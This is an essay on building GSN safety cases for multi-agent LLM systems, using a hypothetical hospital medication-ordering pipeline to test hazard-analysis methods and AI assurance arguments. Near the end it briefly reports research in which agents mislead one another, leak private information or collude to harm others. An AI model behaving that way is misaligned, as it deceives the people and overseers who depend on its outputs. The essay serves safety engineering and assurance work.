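# Safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation for systems of interacting AI agents: which engineering arguments still hold

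## Safety cases, AI agents and the assumption that the parts can be listed

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Operators of nuclear reactors, oil platforms and military aircraft write them, and regulators read them and can object. Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that shows how smaller claims, and finally evidence, support a top claim. Over about sixty years, these industries have accumulated argument patterns, which are reusable outlines with blanks to fill in for a particular system. Engineers use one pattern to argue that the designers found and dealt with every hazard. They use others to argue that the whole is safe because its components are, or that an independent check will catch what the first safeguard misses.

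Organisations now give work to groups of AI agents, which are large language models with instructions, tools and memory that take actions over many steps. Someone has to argue that such a group is safe enough to use, and the obvious approach is to reuse existing safety case patterns. Engineers developed these patterns for systems with parts such as pumps, valves and flight computers, and language models are an unusual kind of part. Whether the patterns still work therefore depends on the assumptions behind each one about the parts of a system.

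### The basic terms

The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) asks British defence suppliers for a safety case that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* complains that safety cases for British military aircraft are too often just a store of documents, with nothing to connect them to the claim.

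A hazard is a potential source of harm. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of water on a staircase. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Engineers writing a safety case state the hazards at the level of the whole system. A language model misreading a number is a failure inside the system, and the hazard is whatever danger the misreading could expose people to.

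Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place. British law requires it to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal set the test in 1949, in a case against the National Coal Board. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may stop only where the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the law can require a measure that costs more than it saves. In HSE's example, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is plainly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. HSE acknowledges that people will sometimes be harmed even where a risk is ALARP. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites, it adds that people tolerate residual risks on the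 understanding that somebody keeps reviewing them.

Most duty-holders settle the ALARP question by following recognised good practice, but little exists for groups of AI agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes a field with no established standards. For a new technology, HSE advises duty-holders to follow whatever good practice applies, and then to weigh each further reduction in risk against its cost from first principles.

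The system boundary determines what the safety argument must cover and what it can assume. The Ministry of Defence defines a system as a combination of elements "with defined boundaries", and includes personnel, procedures and data among the possible elements. This broad definition is useful for AI agents because a paragraph of instructions can matter as much as a piece of software.

### From reactor licences to Piper Alpha

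Safety cases began in British nuclear licensing. A fire at the Windscale plutonium works in 1957 led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, as Nuclear Engineering International recounts in *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. A further Act in 1965 set up a licensing regime that required operators to produce safety cases.

The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases late, after a catastrophe. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the government accepted all of them, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992. Barrell (1992), the head of HSE's offshore division, explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that onshore chemical plants only had to give the regulator certain information,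 whereas offshore operators would have to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate, and the regulator would have to accept or reject the demonstration. He also wanted each case to cover all the activities on a platform and their interaction, and he considered looking at single items of hardware in isolation a known pitfall.

Rules of this kind are goal-based. They state what the operator must achieve and leave the means open, whereas prescriptive rules specify the means. Wilkinson, then an offshore safety official in Australia, illustrates the difference in *Safety Cases* (2002) with two old British factory rules. Regulations of 1965 forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. Many people credited the press rules, along with active inspection, with a dramatic fall in accidents. The Factories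 Act 1961 stated only that "every dangerous part of machinery shall be securely fenced", leaving the factory to work out which parts those were and how to fence them. In January 2005, the British defence ministry moved from prescriptive to goal-based rules. As Hamilton describes in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*, it stopped mandating specific processes and began to require explicit arguments from its suppliers.

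Nobody can yet write the equivalent of the power-press rule for a group of AI agents, because nobody knows which inspection would be enough. That leaves the goal-based route, which relies on the operator's argument and its assumptions. Wilkinson points out that this route is still binding, because once the regulator accepts a safety case, the operator commits an offence by departing from it. He also thinks that writing a safety case does more good than the finished document. While preparing its case, one operator noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million fixing this.

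### What nuclear power, cars and aircraft ask for

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, expects safety cases to link claims to evidence through arguments. Its guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, gives a sample claim that the fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products, both in normal operation and in anticipated faults. The argument explains why the claim holds, with its assumptions and limits, and the evidence might be engineering calculations, experiments or operating records. ONR lets the operator choose the notation but is much stricter about coverage, and expects a fault analysis that identifies all the significant plant faults, with their likelihoods and consequences. The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) keeps that demand, under the heading "complete".

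Carmakers use standards that divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. The manufacturer defines the "item" under study, with its boundary and interfaces, gives each hazardous event an integrity level (a grade of required rigour, here from A to D), and assembles a safety case from the work that follows. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera system works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian in odd light. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a full safety case for a self-driving vehicle. It lists the topics that the argument must address and leaves the design to the maker. Of the three, ISO 21448 comes closest to addressing the problem with language models, because an agent that proposes the wrong dose usually does so without any part malfunctioning.

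Makers of civil avionics software mostly win approval by meeting prescribed objectives. The standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would have minor effects. The developer shows that it met each one, in its requirements, reviews, testing and so on, but need not write a separate argument that the software is safe. By contrast, the Military Aviation Authority's *RA1205* requires a safety case for every aircraft on the UK military register. GSN is an established way to present one, and engineers from Westland Helicopters and the University of York published helicopter case studies in it, but it is not compulsory. The Ministry of Defence's guidance for project teams, ASEMS Online's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, advises against treating cases in other forms as inferior.

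According to the Military Aviation Authority, commercial aviation can manage with separate arguments from the manufacturer, the maintenance firm and the airline because everyone flies in a clearly defined, stable and well-understood context, while military aircraft do not. By that test, a group of AI agents looks much more like a military aircraft than an airliner.

AI developers began adopting safety cases in about 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that these safety cases tend to come at the end of development and to argue from tests that found nothing bad, whereas an engineer would argue from decisions made throughout the design. Aircraft, for example, are safe to fly because of how people designed them, and tests without a crash are only part of the case for their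 safety.

### Agents, alone and in groups

Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a language model inside ordinary software that feeds it observations, carries out the actions it selects and stores context for it. The system runs in a loop in which the model writes a plan, the software carries out an action such as a database query, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model writes the next step. The model's output determines the steps, whereas a programmer fixes them beforehand in a plain workflow. This makes agents flexible but hard to predict. The model's input also has a maximum length. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) note in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that when a long exchange exceeds this limit, the software cuts some text, which may include details such as a patient's allergies.

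A multi-agent system consists of several agents that pass messages or share tools, memory or an environment. In the most orderly arrangement, an orchestrator splits up a task, assigns the pieces to specialised delegates and combines their results. The delegates generally do not see the whole task, so a bad split undermines all the work that follows. In other systems, agents work as peers without a central controller. They may all discuss one problem, or each may handle its own area, as when a personnel agent, an IT agent and a finance agent set up a new employee's access and pay. Some frameworks also let agents start other agents during a run, with instructions written then for the specific task.

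Who controls the system matters as much as its layout. An organisation that runs all the agents can fix their model versions, permissions and connections, and can switch parts of the system off. In an open system, agents from different companies interact, perhaps with conflicting aims, and nobody has authority over the whole. The focus here is on systems run by one organisation, because the old arguments are most likely to hold for them. Even for these systems, Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are each safe may not be safe together.

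### A hospital with four agents

A hypothetical hospital uses four AI agents to order medication. The record agent summarises the patient record, the ordering agent proposes a medication order, the checking agent checks it, and the submitting agent sends it to the pharmacy. The hazard is that the pharmacy receives a harmful order, such as one for the wrong drug, a dose ten times too high, or penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it. This hazard need not lead to harm, because a pharmacist might still catch the order.

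The boundary includes the four agents and their models, instructions, tools, memory and messages. The record, the pharmacy and the hospital staff lie outside it, and the safety case has to state its assumptions about them. All numbers for this hospital are illustrative. Suppose that it handles 1,000 orders a day and that one order in 10,000 is harmful when it arrives at the pharmacy. The hazard then occurs about once every ten days. Whether the hospital may accept that rate depends on how badly the orders could hurt people and how much a further safeguard would cost, which is the ALARP question again.

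### Three assumptions about the parts

Most of the argument patterns rely on the assumptions that somebody can list the parts of the system, that each part behaves stably, and that an engineer can analyse each part's failures separately from the others.

The list of parts comes first because everything else depends on it. An analyst can't find every significant fault without knowing what there is to go wrong. A reactor has a great many parts, but its drawings show them all. If agents can start more agents, or look for partners on a network as they work, the list isn't final until the run is over. The hospital can quite easily fix its list at four agents by forbidding both, but the analyst also has to account for everything that influences those agents, which is much harder to list. What the ordering agent does depends on its instructions, its model version, its tools and any text in its input,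 so a stray sentence in a nurse's note could steer it as surely as its own instructions do.

Stable behaviour can include failures. A relief valve that sticks once in a thousand demands is stable if it keeps sticking at about that rate, because engineers can then use last year's tests to predict something about next year. Reid and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that agents are stable in this sense. A small change of wording can alter an agent's output dramatically, performance can decline as an exchange gets longer, and an agent that handles expert problems may fail at an easier, related one. The same input can also produce different actions on different runs, but this is probably the least worrying reason, since valves fail at random too and engineers know how to reason about chance. It is more serious when the failure rate itself changes with untested wording or a new version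 of the model, which is why Reid and colleagues want agents retested after any update.

Engineers who analyse failures separately still accept that parts affect each other, and Barrell was arguing against the mistake of ignoring this. They rely on effects travelling along known connections in forms they can describe, such as a pressure, a voltage or a number within a stated range. Agents mostly send each other prose, and a false statement in good prose looks just like a true one. Reid and colleagues give the example of an imaginary manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The procurement agent trusts the forecast and orders materials for 105,000 units. Something similar could happen in the hospital. The record agent leaves out an allergy, the ordering agent proposes a sensible drug for the patient as described, the checking agent reads the same summary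 and approves the order, and the submitting agent sends it. An engineer who examined the agents one at a time would find a fault only in the record agent.

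## How Goal Structuring Notation lays out a safety argument

A long safety case could describe each of the hospital's four agents without mentioning the missing allergy, and readers might not notice the omission. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, complained that safety cases often communicate their arguments poorly. Researchers at the University of York had developed GSN in the early 1990s to make the argument visible. They drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who distinguished between a claim, the facts offered for it, and the general rule that connects the two. By 2004, the safety case for the Tornado, a military jet, used GSN in two annexes and explained the symbols in a third, *Annex A to Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004).

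The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body, sets out the current rules in the third version of its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The club's working group of engineers and academics maintains the notation.

### The symbols and the links

| Element | Drawn as | What the writer puts in it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | One claim, worded as a sentence that is either true or false |
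| Strategy | Parallelogram | A short description of how the goals below support the goal above |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | A definition or document that fixes what the claim is about |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the writer deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for wording a claim, or choosing a strategy, in this way |
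| Undeveloped goal | Rectangle with a hollow diamond below | A claim that still lacks an argument |

Two kinds of link join these elements. A "supported by" link has a solid arrowhead and runs down the page, from a claim to whatever supports it. An "in context of" link has a hollow arrowhead and usually runs sideways, to a context, an assumption or a justification. "Supported by" links may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself, even indirectly.

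Contexts and assumptions apply to everything below the element they are attached to, whereas a justification applies only to the element it is attached to. Writers therefore don't have to redraw a context or assumption at every level, but a claim on page 40 can depend on an assumption drawn on page 2.

### Building a fragment for the hospital

Kelly set out a six-step method for drawing these diagrams in his doctoral thesis at York in the late 1990s. SCSC reproduces it, using a factory press as the example. For the hospital, it might go like this:

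1. State the top goal: "The medication-ordering system is acceptably safe to use in this hospital."
2. Add the context for that goal. One element refers to a list of the four agents with their model versions, instructions, tools and permissions, and another to a description of the wards and patients.
3. Choose a strategy: "Argument over each listed type of harmful order."
4. Add the context for the strategy, which here is the list. Suppose that it has two entries, orders that conflict with a recorded allergy and overdoses. The writer also attaches an assumption that the allergies in the patient record are correct.
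5. Turn the strategy into sub-goals: "Orders that conflict with a recorded allergy are sufficiently unlikely to reach the pharmacy" and "Overdoses are sufficiently unlikely to reach the pharmacy." Each sub-goal then goes through the same steps.
6. Once a claim is specific enough, refer to the evidence for it. For overdoses, the hospital has a report on tests of the software that submits orders.

The top goal names the hospital because, according to ASEMS Online, "System X is acceptably safe" is a less powerful claim than one that adds how and where people will operate the system. The writer can still leave "acceptably safe" undefined, because the argument below the goal gives the phrase its meaning.

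SCSC would call it a leap of faith to attach the test report directly to the overdose goal, because a reader couldn't tell how the report supports the goal. The writer therefore puts another goal between them: "The submission software refuses any dose above the maximum for that drug." The allergy goal has no evidence yet, so the writer marks it with a hollow diamond.

Sometimes the evidence covers less than the claim. If the hospital tested the software only on tablets, the writer has to narrow the lowest claim to tablets, then go back up the diagram and check whether each claim that relied on it, including the top goal, needs narrowing too.

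### Blanks, modules and doubts

In *Safety Case Patterns*, Kelly and McDermid observed that engineers kept reusing the same approaches to arguing safety, especially within one field. GSN has extra marks for drawing these approaches as argument patterns. A small triangle marks an element that the writer must fill in. A solid ball on a link means that the branch below it repeats, with the number of repeats written beside the ball if known. Other marks show that a branch is optional or that the writer must choose among several. To turn the hospital fragment into a pattern, the writer would replace the two sub-goals with a single goal about "{type of harmful order}" and put a ball on the link above it.

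A pattern also needs a written description, which SCSC says should include the circumstances in which the pattern applies, the assumptions behind it and the work that remains after someone has used it. Anyone who borrows a pattern from aviation for a group of agents should probably read this description before looking at the diagram. One of SCSC's examples is a template for arguing that software is safe within a larger system. It repeats a branch for every hazard to which the software may contribute. A table supplies these hazards, such as three for an aircraft's brake software and two for its fuel software. The template also includes, in a single oval, the large assumption that somebody has correctly identified all the system's hazards.

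*Hierarchical Safety Cases* (Denney and Whiteside, 2012) gives 490 to 660 pages as the typical length of a safety case for a medium-sized North Sea production platform. Writers can divide a large argument into modules, perhaps with a different company responsible for each. An "away goal" repeats a claim that another module supports, so the writer can rely on it without redrawing the argument. A contract between modules records which claims support which, and whether their contexts agree. (Engineers also write contracts for the components themselves, to reason from the parts to the whole.) In SCSC's example, one module needs a property to hold seven days a week, but another supports it only from Monday to Friday, so the contract is invalid however good the weekday evidence is. A hospital could easily make the same mistake by relying on a model supplier's tests of neatly typed records when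 its own nurses write in abbreviations.

An assurance claim point is a solid square on a link or an element. It marks a place where a separate argument justifies confidence in that link or element. SCSC illustrates this with a hypothetical insulin pump, whose design documents would be misleading if a patient had altered the pump. The confidence argument is that nobody has reported such tampering and that the pump's own checks would probably reveal it. In the hospital, an obvious place for a square is the list of model versions, which may be out of date.

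The 2021 version also lets people draw objections. A dashed arrow runs from a counter-claim or a piece of counter-evidence to the element or link it challenges, and a cross marks anything the challenge defeats. Suppose the ordering agent, in a trial, proposes 600 milligrams of paracetamol for a baby who needs 60. The submission software accepts the order because the maximum in its table, 1,000 milligrams, is for adults. The test report is still accurate, and the software still refuses every dose above its maximum, so the challenge belongs on the link between the claim about the software's maximum and the claim about overdoses. If the hospital treated only adults, the writer could challenge this objection and restore the link. Experts have to judge how far a defeat spreads up the diagram. Reviewers use such challenges, or defeaters, to test a finished case.

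Many recent safety cases for AI use a related notation called claims-arguments-evidence, or CAE. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines CAE's "argument" as a rule that connects what we know or assume to the claim. This is close to Toulmin's general rule, and it makes the reasoning step one of the notation's three basic parts. In GSN, a writer should be able to delete every strategy without changing the logic, because the goals should already contain the whole argument. GSN does, however, have separate symbols for contexts, assumptions and justifications. Converting a safety case from one notation to the other mostly means redrawing it, and doesn't strengthen a weak step in the argument.

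### A tidy diagram can carry a bad argument

Drawing two sub-goals under a goal formally means that if both sub-goals are true, the goal is true. Denney and Whiteside compare GSN diagrams to proof trees, with strategies as rules of inference, but they also note that core GSN has few rules of syntax and no semantics. The notation therefore provides no way to check whether a step is valid.

SCSC calls safety arguments "generally inductive", meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable but don't guarantee it. It gives the example of a car travelling at 80 miles an hour. One might conclude that the driver is breaking the speed limit, but if the car is on a private road, the conclusion is false even though the premise is true. Safety arguments can fail in the same way, because nobody can list every fact that might matter. Lee and colleagues instead describe traditional engineering as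 mainly deductive, on the model of "if all components are safe, the system is safe". SCSC's description seems better, even for traditional machinery.

The hospital fragment breaks none of GSN's rules, but its list of harmful orders omits orders for the wrong drug. Every goal below the strategy could be true and well supported even if the system regularly sent the wrong drug. A software tool can find loops and unsupported claims, but it can't find a hazard that nobody wrote down. ASEMS Online warns that GSN can give an "unrealistic impression of rigour" when people apply it poorly, and that reviewers find it harder to spot omissions than to criticise what is there.

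Experts can read the same drawing in different ways. Suppose the hospital supports its top goal with two strategies, one based on tests of the agents and one on checks in the submission software. According to SCSC, drawing both means that the goal depends on both. Denney and Whiteside instead describe goals with several strategies, each of which supports the goal independently, for extra assurance. If a model update invalidates the tests, the top goal loses necessary support on the first reading but only some extra assurance on the second. SCSC's own guidance on defeat confuses matters further, because it allows a goal to stand, though weakened, after losing one of its supporting goals. A careful writer would state in plain words which meaning applies.

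### What the notation assumes about the system

GSN itself places no conditions on components, so a rectangle can hold a claim about a valve, a nurse or a language model. Conditions come from the strategy the writer chooses, and the most common strategies divide something into parts.

An argument "for each component" needs a finite list of components. A pattern can leave the number of branches open, but a finished case must list every component. If agents can start other agents during a run, the writer could instead divide the argument by type of agent, and claim that every new agent will use one of three approved sets of instructions. That would work if ordinary software enforced the restriction. If the agents write the instructions themselves, the writer can't list the types in advance either.

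A safety argument can cover every component and still leave out the interactions between them. SCSC illustrates "divide and conquer" with a system that is safe because sub-systems A, B and C are each safe, and the diagram has no goal about interactions between them. The hospital's four agents would produce four goals this way, but they also form eleven combinations of two or more, including six pairs. Twenty agents form over a million combinations, including 190 pairs. Most of these will never matter, but someone has to decide which do, and an argument with one branch per agent doesn't prompt that decision.

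A finished diagram also describes only one configuration. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* lists design changes, new evidence and new regulations as challenges to a safety case during a system's life. SCSC suggests keeping an index of module versions, tied to the product version that the argument covers. This suits an aircraft, whose modifications go through a workshop and are documented. But in the hospital, someone can create a new configuration by editing a sentence in the ordering agent's instructions. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may also update a model without notice.

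After such a change, the context attached to the top goal is wrong. Because context applies to everything below it, the whole argument is now about a system that the hospital no longer runs, even though the diagram has not changed. The hospital can prevent some of this by keeping the model version fixed and requiring approval for new instructions. Memory is harder to control, because if the agents store notes from one order to the next, their behaviour can change without anyone editing anything. The writer therefore has to decide whether the stored notes belong in the configuration.

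### Templates for AI systems

Lee and colleagues, mostly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, have tried to build a set of reusable safety arguments for AI. They first reviewed 112 studies and found familiar weaknesses. Writers often claimed that a system was no worse than an existing one without saying how good the existing one was, or how much worse would be too much. At most a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after deployment.

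Their templates use CAE. The writer picks a type of claim, such as that a system is safe only for certain users and inputs, or that it is safe because it can't reach outside databases. The writer then picks from six families of argument and seven of evidence. The evidence ranges from tests and field data to formal proofs and studies of a model's internal workings. The templates also include four ready-made patterns for hazards found only in testing, tasks with no agreed right answer, systems that keep changing, and decisions that depend on numerical thresholds. The pattern for changing systems is directly relevant to the configuration problem because its top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update.

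The case study concerns government tenders, which two people normally score independently. In a pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two people. Nobody trained the model on earlier decisions, which was sensible because doing so could have inflated its agreement with the human reviewers. Tenders have no correct scores, so the claim in the safety case is only that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. In a trial on 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency rate was 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human with the model. The acceptance threshold was 5%, and Lee and colleagues conclude that organisations can safely adopt the new process.

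The evidence is weaker than that. A difference of 0.2 percentage points in 200 tenders is less than half a tender, so the figures suggest that the two processes are about equally consistent and give little reason to think the new one is better. The 5% threshold is also ambiguous, because the paper's formula applies it to the difference between the two processes, but the test applies it to the new process's own rate. If the limit applied to the difference, the new process could have been inconsistent 8% of the time and still passed. The trial also measured fairness, but the paper gives figures only for inconsistency.

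Agreement is a poor measure of safety because a model that made all the same mistakes as the human scorer would agree perfectly. The template helps by putting the word "fair" in the claim, so readers can look for the matching evidence and see that there are no figures. But it has not yet been tested on a system like the hospital's. In the pilot, one model and one person scored the same documents separately, and no agent had to rely on what another had written.

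## Arguing that every hazard has been found and dealt with

The hospital listed two kinds of harmful orders, allergy conflicts and overdoses, but left out orders for the wrong drug. An omission like this most weakens a hazard-directed argument, probably the most familiar pattern in safety cases. In this pattern, an engineer lists the hazards, shows that the design eliminates each one or makes it sufficiently unlikely, and concludes that the system is acceptably safe.

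The hospital's GSN fragment follows this pattern, with one branch for each type of harmful order, but its conclusion also depends on the list of types being adequate. Suppose the hospital cuts allergy conflicts and overdoses to one order in a million each, while wrong-drug orders, which nobody listed, get through once in 10,000. Out of every million orders, 102 would be harmful, and more work on the two existing branches could prevent at most two of them.

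Feakins and colleagues put hazard identification first in risk management, before assessing, controlling and monitoring the risks, so a gap in the list of hazards affects all the later work. Nobody can tell that the list is complete just by reading it. Engineers therefore defend it by explaining how they made it, including who took part, which past accidents they studied and which method of analysis they used.

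### Working up from the parts or down from the harm

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists a system's components and the ways each can fail, then works out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. Many analysts also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. The method suits a relief valve, which has few failure modes beyond sticking open, sticking closed and leaking. A language model can produce any text, so its list of failure modes includes only the categories the analyst thinks of.

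Wibowo and Polyzos similarly work upward from the parts of an agent. They divide it into a model, memory, design patterns, tools and guardrails, and look for weaknesses in each. This turns up real problems. For example, they warn that when software shortens a long exchange to a summary, the summary may lose a subtle safety constraint.

Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction. The analyst puts one hazard at the top and works down through its possible causes, joining them with AND where the hazard needs all of them and OR where any one is enough. In the hospital, an order that conflicts with an allergy reaches the pharmacy if the ordering agent proposes it AND the checking agent approves it. The ordering agent might propose it because the record agent left out the allergy OR because it disregarded an allergy that was in the summary. The tree therefore contains two minimal cut sets,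 the smallest combinations of events that produce the hazard: an omitted allergy plus a wrong approval, and a disregarded allergy plus a wrong approval. Fault trees are good for finding the causes of a hazard, but someone has to identify the hazard first.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) partly because accidents can happen without any component failing. In 1999 NASA lost Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft designed to land using its engines. Investigators concluded that the sensors in its legs had probably produced a brief signal as the legs unfolded, and that the software had treated this signal as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The sensors had behaved as engineers knew they might, and the software had met its written requirements.

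Leveson and Thomas set out the method in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). The analyst begins with losses, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. Next comes a diagram of who or what controls what, with the commands going down and the feedback coming back up. For every command, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe:

- The controller doesn't give it when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it does harm.
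- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or goes on too long.

The last step is to work out how each of these could come about, which often involves a controller with wrong or outdated information.

### The same link, analysed twice

The record agent's summary to the ordering agent is a good test of FMEA, because the allergy was missing from that summary. An analyst would treat the record agent as the component and the summary as its output. The summary might not arrive, or it might describe the wrong patient, leave something out, add something false or change a number. For an omitted allergy, the analyst would trace the effect through the ordering and checking agents to the pharmacy, so FMEA can find this failure. It is also good for finding ordinary technical faults, such as a database query that times out and returns an empty allergy field, which the record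 agent then summarises as "no known allergies".

An analyst using STPA would start with the loss, which is a patient harmed by medication or the lack of it. The ordering agent is the controller, the proposed order is its command, and the summary is the feedback it receives about the patient.

| How the order is unsafe | What might happen |
|---|---|
| Missing when the patient needs it | The summary lists insulin among the medicines that the patient takes at home. The ordering agent treats it as already supplied and proposes none. |
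| Given when it does harm | The summary, correct at 9:00, lists no allergies. A nurse records a penicillin allergy at 9:10, and the ordering agent proposes penicillin at 9:15. |
| Given at the wrong time | The summary mentions that a doctor has requested a blood test. The ordering agent proposes an antibiotic before anyone has taken the blood, which can spoil the result. |
| Continued too long | Each summary covers the last 24 hours and describes a patient in pain. The ordering agent renews a strong painkiller every day for weeks. |

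None of these examples requires a false statement or a breach of instructions. FMEA can list "summary out of date" as a failure mode of the record agent once somebody has thought of it, but a summary that was correct when written doesn't look like a failure to an analyst examining that agent alone. STPA leads the analyst to the problem more directly, because it begins with the order and the patient's condition at that moment.

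The hospital defined its hazard as a harmful order reaching the pharmacy. The insulin example also shows that this definition leaves out missing orders, which never reach the pharmacy. The hospital must either add a second hazard or state the assumption that doctors and nurses will notice the missing drug. A team that started from the four agents could have analysed them at length without questioning the definition.

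STPA doesn't guarantee a complete list either. Its four prompts cover the general ways a command can go wrong, but the analyst still has to imagine the circumstances. That is manageable for a valve with two commands, but the ordering agent can propose thousands of combinations of drug and dose, for patients with any mixture of illnesses, based on a page of prose. The analyst also needs a correct diagram of who controls what, which is hard to draw for agents that work as peers.

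### Borrowing other people's lists

Analysts can supplement their own imagination with published lists of multi-agent failures. Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes:

- An error passes from agent to agent and grows.
- Agents misunderstand each other, lose information or talk in circles.
- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Agents reinforce each other's mistakes by conforming.
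- An agent acts on wrong assumptions about what another knows or wants.
- Agents pursue individually reasonable goals that produce a bad joint result.

They chose these as the most salient for systems under one organisation's control, focused more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones, and did not aim for a complete list.

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) has a firmer empirical basis. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), experts studied about 150 trajectories, each the full sequence of messages, decisions and actions in one run. They identified 14 failure modes in three categories: poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of the work. The experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A language model then labelled a larger collection,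 which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports as 1,642 trajectories from seven software frameworks. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the model's agreement with the experts was 94% by accuracy and 0.77 by kappa.

Those figures show that people, and to a lesser extent a model, can apply the 14 labels consistently. But two annotators with the same incomplete list can agree perfectly, so the figures are not evidence that the list is complete. Finer judgements about causes are less consistent. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, different models judging the same final answers disagreed about why the runs had failed.

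*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) is more theoretical and divides failures by the agents' incentives. Miscoordination happens between agents that share a goal, conflict happens between agents whose goals differ, and collusion happens when agents cooperate in a way that harms others. Seven risk factors, such as information asymmetries and network effects, cut across these categories. The scheme covers nearly every failure between agents, but its categories are too broad to help an analyst decide what to check. The missing allergy would count as miscoordination, as would most of what could go wrong between the hospital's agents.

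Later work has found failures that fit the older lists badly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes forecasting agents that settled on the midpoint of their estimates, a failure that matches no single MAST entry cleanly. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues studied agents that worked for different people or organisations and held private documents. These agents could leak secrets or mislead each other in ways that matter much less in a cooperative team. Shekkizhar and colleagues derived 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs, and they describe the list as "not exhaustive" even though new runs eventually stopped adding to it.

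They saw no agent go back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, a finding that bears directly on the hospital. In one run, an agent working on an antitrust case reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, although another agent that it had never contacted had it. The agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so these failures lend some support to a prediction by Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). They predicted that better models alone won't remove every failure in MAST, because some come from how people organise the group.

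*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) partly answers how much data a complete list of hazards would need, using 3,211 failed trajectories and 26 detailed labels. Random samples of 50 trajectories contained about 81% of the labels on average, samples of 500 contained 95%, and samples of 2,000 contained 99%. The full set contained all 26 because the labels came from it, so any failure that never occurred in the set is missing from these figures. The slowest labels to appear included misread tool output and poor information sharing, either of which could cause the hospital to miss a patient's allergy.

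That collection also contains only failed runs, a gap that more data of the same kind wouldn't close. The analysis in *Ask Your Advisor* likewise leaves out successful runs. If the hospital's four agents process an order smoothly and send penicillin to an allergic patient, a simple measure of task completion counts that as a success. None of the lists supports a claim that the hospital has found every hazard, but an analyst can still use them as prompts, asking whether each failure could cause one of the losses. This would probably have caught the missing allergy.

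### Situations that nobody has thought of

ISO 21448, the car standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, lets a carmaker argue that a car is safe without claiming to have found every hazard. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the carmaker knows about them. The carmaker deals with known hazardous situations by improving the design or restricting its use. It searches for unknown ones through road tests, simulations and similar methods, and deals with those it finds in the same way. It must also argue that the remaining unknown situations pose an acceptably low risk, and keep watching for them after the car goes on sale.

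This suits the hospital better than a claim of completeness, because it treats the risk from unlisted hazards as something to estimate. That risk is hard to estimate, though. A carmaker can at least test on the kinds of roads its customers use. The hospital could similarly let the agents propose orders for real patients without sending them, while doctors prescribe as usual. But a failure that occurs once in 10,000 orders has an 82% chance of not appearing in a trial of 2,000 orders. The ordering agent also works from whatever the record agent writes, so a new model for the record agent can create situations that the trial never covered.

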